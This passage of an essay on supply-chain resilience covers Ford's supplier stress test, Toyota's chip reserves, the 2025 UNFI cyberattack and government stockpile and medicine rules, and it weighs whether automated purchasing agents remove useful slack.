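The recovery time also depends on what other customers do. Supply Chain Digest explains that a firm can recover before the damaged plant reopens if another plant makes up the volume. Each of the ten pump manufacturers in the opening example would have passed the test on that basis, but eight faced a recovery time of up to four months once all ten turned to plant D. Simchi-Levi and colleagues mention that an extended model could include this kind of congestion at backup suppliers, but a single firm would rarely have the data about its competitors that such a model needs.

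### What the stress test found at Ford

In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Ford later worked with Simchi-Levi and colleagues for three years to build the stress test into its purchasing systems. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of its more than 4,000 direct supplier sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished.

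In one run covering 4,534 sites, an outage at any one of 2,773 would not have reduced Ford's vehicle sales, while one at any of 408 others would have had a very high impact. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. The size of the loss did not correlate with how much Ford spent at a site. For example, the test identified a cheap sensor that many vehicles needed but the purchasing group had given little attention. A purchasing agent that ranked parts by spending would have overlooked it too.

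Ford gave about 1,500 additional sites a larger share of its risk-management resources. It also found that it was monitoring more than 400 sites whose failure would hardly matter. Simchi-Levi and colleagues calculate that Ford would lose between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue from a two-week outage at one of the newly prioritised sites. These figures are model estimates, and the study doesn't measure how many real stoppages the changes prevented.

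Disruptions at suppliers of cheap but essential parts are also the hardest to protect against. Ford spends too little with these suppliers to demand that they open a second factory, and a few low-cost manufacturers often dominate the market. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest designing products around standard components, so that a firm buys enough from one supplier to insist on two sites. Extra stock of these parts costs little, but holding it goes against the policy of keeping as little stock as possible.

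The test can also lead a firm to remove slack, because a very long time to survive may mean the firm holds too much stock. An agent can cut stock much faster than a firm can find a second source, so the firm could let the agent cut stock of safe parts only as the firm builds up protection for risky ones.

### Toyota's chip reserves

Toyota was known for running its factories with very little stock. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, it needed six months to get production outside Japan back to normal. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that it lost production of 800,000 vehicles. Shirouzu, in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, reports that Toyota then listed 500 priority items and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long an order took to arrive. Parts suppliers, chip makers and chip traders hold this stock. Toyota pays for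 it by giving back part of the annual price cuts it demands from suppliers.

The reserves worked well at first. In early 2021, a worldwide chip shortage forced Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and Honda to slow or stop some production. Toyota kept production largely on target until May, according to Fortune (2021), and expected chip-related factory closures to reduce its output in Japan by 20,000 vehicles, less than 1% of a year's production there. In the second quarter, it sold more vehicles in North America than any other carmaker.

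In August, however, Toyota announced that it would make 40% fewer cars in September than planned. Covid-19 had disrupted suppliers in Vietnam that made wire harnesses, which hold a car's cables, and suppliers in Malaysia that packaged chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a single COVID case rocked the world's biggest carmaker* (2021). The Japan Times (2021) reported that Toyota made 512,765 vehicles in September, 43% below its initial plan of 900,000. Toyota cut its October plan by another 330,000 vehicles but kept its annual profit forecast, according to its *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021).

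A reserve of two to six months can cover a long factory closure, but by August the chip shortage had lasted about nine months. A chip reserve also doesn't help when wire harnesses are missing. Toyota's suppliers had more than 400 plants in Malaysia and Vietnam, so a backup supplier in the same region could easily have failed at the same time. The reserves gave Toyota several months to adapt but did not protect it from a region-wide outbreak.

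Toyota's good start to 2021 had other causes too. Its engineers knew an unusual amount about how chips worked, and Harman, which makes car audio systems, had agreed to give Toyota priority. Chips that suppliers had stored before the shortage added to the total supply, while priority during the shortage only moved chips from one carmaker to another.

### Staff who can work without the ordering system

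On 5 June 2025, the US grocery distributor United Natural Foods (UNFI) found intruders in its computer network and shut the whole network down the next day. UNFI is the main supplier of Whole Foods and serves more than 30,000 locations, according to The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income*. Its warehouses still had goods, but the systems for ordering, selecting and shipping them had stopped.

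A forklift operator quoted in Transport Topics' *UNFI Hack Leaves Some Whole Foods Shelves Bare* said that managers could not phone staff to tell them to stay home. Two days after the shutdown, some drivers returned and prepared shipments with pen and paper. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network's vulnerability* (2025) reported that shelves emptied in shops across the country and some pharmacies could not fill prescriptions.

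UNFI (2025) reported that most of its distribution centres were shipping again by 13 June, partly through manual workarounds, and that it had restored its core systems by 26 June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack lowered the company's sales growth for the quarter by about 5%, which would be roughly $400 million of sales.

Staff who can work without the system are slack too. Suppose a distributor's systems are down for ten days. If staff can ship 40% of the normal volume by hand from the first day, shops miss six days' deliveries instead of ten. If staff first need four days to work out how to do it, shops miss 7.6 days' deliveries.

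A purchasing agent makes this slack look useless, because nobody needs the manual procedure while the agent is working. UNFI's outage came from a cyberattack, but a firm that switches off a faulty agent needs the same fallback to keep placing orders. It could practise by turning the agent off for a day twice a year. Staff would work from printed lists of essential products, usual quantities and suppliers' phone numbers, and the firm would measure how much of the normal volume they could handle.

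### Requirements, subsidies and public reserves

A firm has little reason to pay for slack that benefits only its customers, so governments sometimes require it. EU countries must hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. Since 2023, Germany has required manufacturers to keep six months' stock of medicines they supply under discount contracts with health insurers. In the US, makers of certain essential drugs must have a plan to maintain supply if a factory fails.

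New EU pharmaceutical rules will enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). They let member states require companies to supply enough medicine to meet patients' needs. Such requirements put the cost on manufacturers, who will try to pass it on to buyers. This is reasonable if the buyers benefit, but a manufacturer that cannot raise its price may stop making the product.

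Subsidies avoid that problem at the taxpayer's expense. The European Parliament approved the Critical Medicines Act in November 2026 by 592 votes to 35. The act sets criteria for projects that expand or modernise medicine production in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). Companies that accept public money must give priority to supplying the EU, and five or more countries can buy medicines jointly. According to Apotheke Adhoc's *Critical Medicines Act*, two German industry associations expect the act to have little effect in Germany, because German law already covers stockholding and the subsidies are far too small.

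Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 subsidises companies' own plans to build up stock or production capacity for designated products. The first 11 products included semiconductors, antibiotics and fertiliser, and the initial budget was about ¥1 trillion. Companies can choose the cheapest form of slack, but officials still have to judge whether a company would have paid for it without the subsidy.

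The US is building a reserve of critical minerals with public and private money. In February 2026, the US Export-Import Bank approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, which will store the minerals for manufacturers. Institutional investors will provide another $1.67 billion, and the manufacturers will pay upfront fees, according to Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*. Fortnam (2026), in *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders But They Want More Details*, reports that manufacturers will decide which minerals to store. Charging manufacturers gives them a reason to ask only for what they need, but they are likely to choose the minerals that protect their own profits rather than those that matter most to their customers.

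Reserves also take time to build. The Pentagon has a separate plan for stocks of minerals, fuel and munitions inside the US. Lin (2026), in *On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War*, reports that filling them will take years, even with a $2 billion deal for tungsten. There is some evidence that managing public stocks helps. Martin and colleagues cite research finding that policies for managing gas stocks in Austria and Germany were central to limiting the loss of output in 2022.

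### Shared information and joint planning

Finding out which suppliers are shared costs less than keeping a reserve. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 requires certain large manufacturers to map, at least every three years, where their strategic materials come from. It also sets a 2030 target that no single country outside the EU supplies more than 65% of the EU's consumption of any strategic raw material. Checks would need to be far more frequent for a purchasing agent that moves its orders in an afternoon.

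A neutral body could collect the names of suppliers and plants from every firm in an industry and look for overlaps. It could then tell each pump manufacturer that its two suppliers use the same plant, or that nine other firms also rely on plant D as their backup.

Firms may also need to act together. Suppose a long outage at plant A has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost each of the ten manufacturers £2 million. Protection is then worth £40,000 a year to each manufacturer, or £400,000 to all ten. Keeping a production line at plant B ready to supply them all would cost £300,000 a year. No manufacturer would pay that alone, but each would benefit from paying an equal share, which is £30,000.

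If three manufacturers refused to pay, each of the remaining seven would owe almost £43,000, and the line would no longer be worth paying for. The contract could discourage this by giving first claim on plant B's output to the manufacturers that pay. It would have to bind them for several years, or an agent that looks for savings every day would propose leaving after the first quiet month.

### Objections to required and public buffers

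Rules that require slack can protect inefficient firms. If every manufacturer must have a second supplier, the rule can keep an expensive supplier in business. The Critical Medicines Act also rewards suppliers for the share of their production in the EU, which could favour costly local factories over cheaper reliable ones elsewhere. A rule that sets how long a firm must be able to survive an outage, and lets the firm choose how, gives less protection to any particular supplier. The Ford results are also a reason not to treat all suppliers alike. A disruption at 61% of the sites would have caused no lost sales, so extra stock from those sites would have wasted money.

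Public reserves may lead firms to hold less stock themselves. Suppose a manufacturer keeps four weeks' supply of a mineral, and the government creates a reserve that could supply it for three. If the manufacturer's agent counts the reserve as the firm's own stock, it will cut what the firm holds to one week. The total is still four weeks, but taxpayers now pay for three of them. The government could reduce this effect by charging a high price for emergency supplies, or by giving priority to firms that have kept an agreed stock.

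Filling a reserve can also cause the shortage it is meant to relieve. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US defence contractors, has warned that Project Vault could compete with its members for scarce minerals and make prices more volatile, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). EXIM rejects this and calls the project a "shock absorber for American manufacturers". Both could be right at different times, since the reserve takes minerals off the market while filling and adds to supply when it releases them. A flexible filling schedule helps. In 2025 the EU relaxed its target for filling gas storage by 1 November, after complaints that the fixed date was pushing up summer prices.

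Firms may also be afraid to use a buffer that the law requires. The economist Charles Goodhart compared such rules to a town's requirement that one taxi always wait at the station, which means that a traveller who arrives late at night cannot take the last one. Banks may have behaved this way during the pandemic. In 2021, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, found some indication that those with little capital above their required buffers had lent less. The authorities can encourage firms to use a buffer by formally lowering the requirement during a crisis. Japan did this with oil in March 2022, when it cut the stock that companies must hold from 70 days to 66.

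Sharing data on suppliers and stock may help competitors collude. If a firm's pricing agent learns that a rival has only two days of stock left, it can raise its own price without any agreement. The neutral body should therefore keep prices and individual firms' stock levels to itself, and tell each firm only about the plants it relies on. In an emergency, competition authorities can temporarily permit closer cooperation. In April 2020, for example, the European Commission assured makers of generic drugs that they could coordinate to prevent shortages of hospital medicines for Covid-19 patients.

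It is less clear what the body should tell the suppliers. If plant D's owner learned that ten manufacturers had no other backup, it could demand a very high price during an outage. But it would also have a reason to build spare capacity, especially if the manufacturers agreed a price with it in advance.
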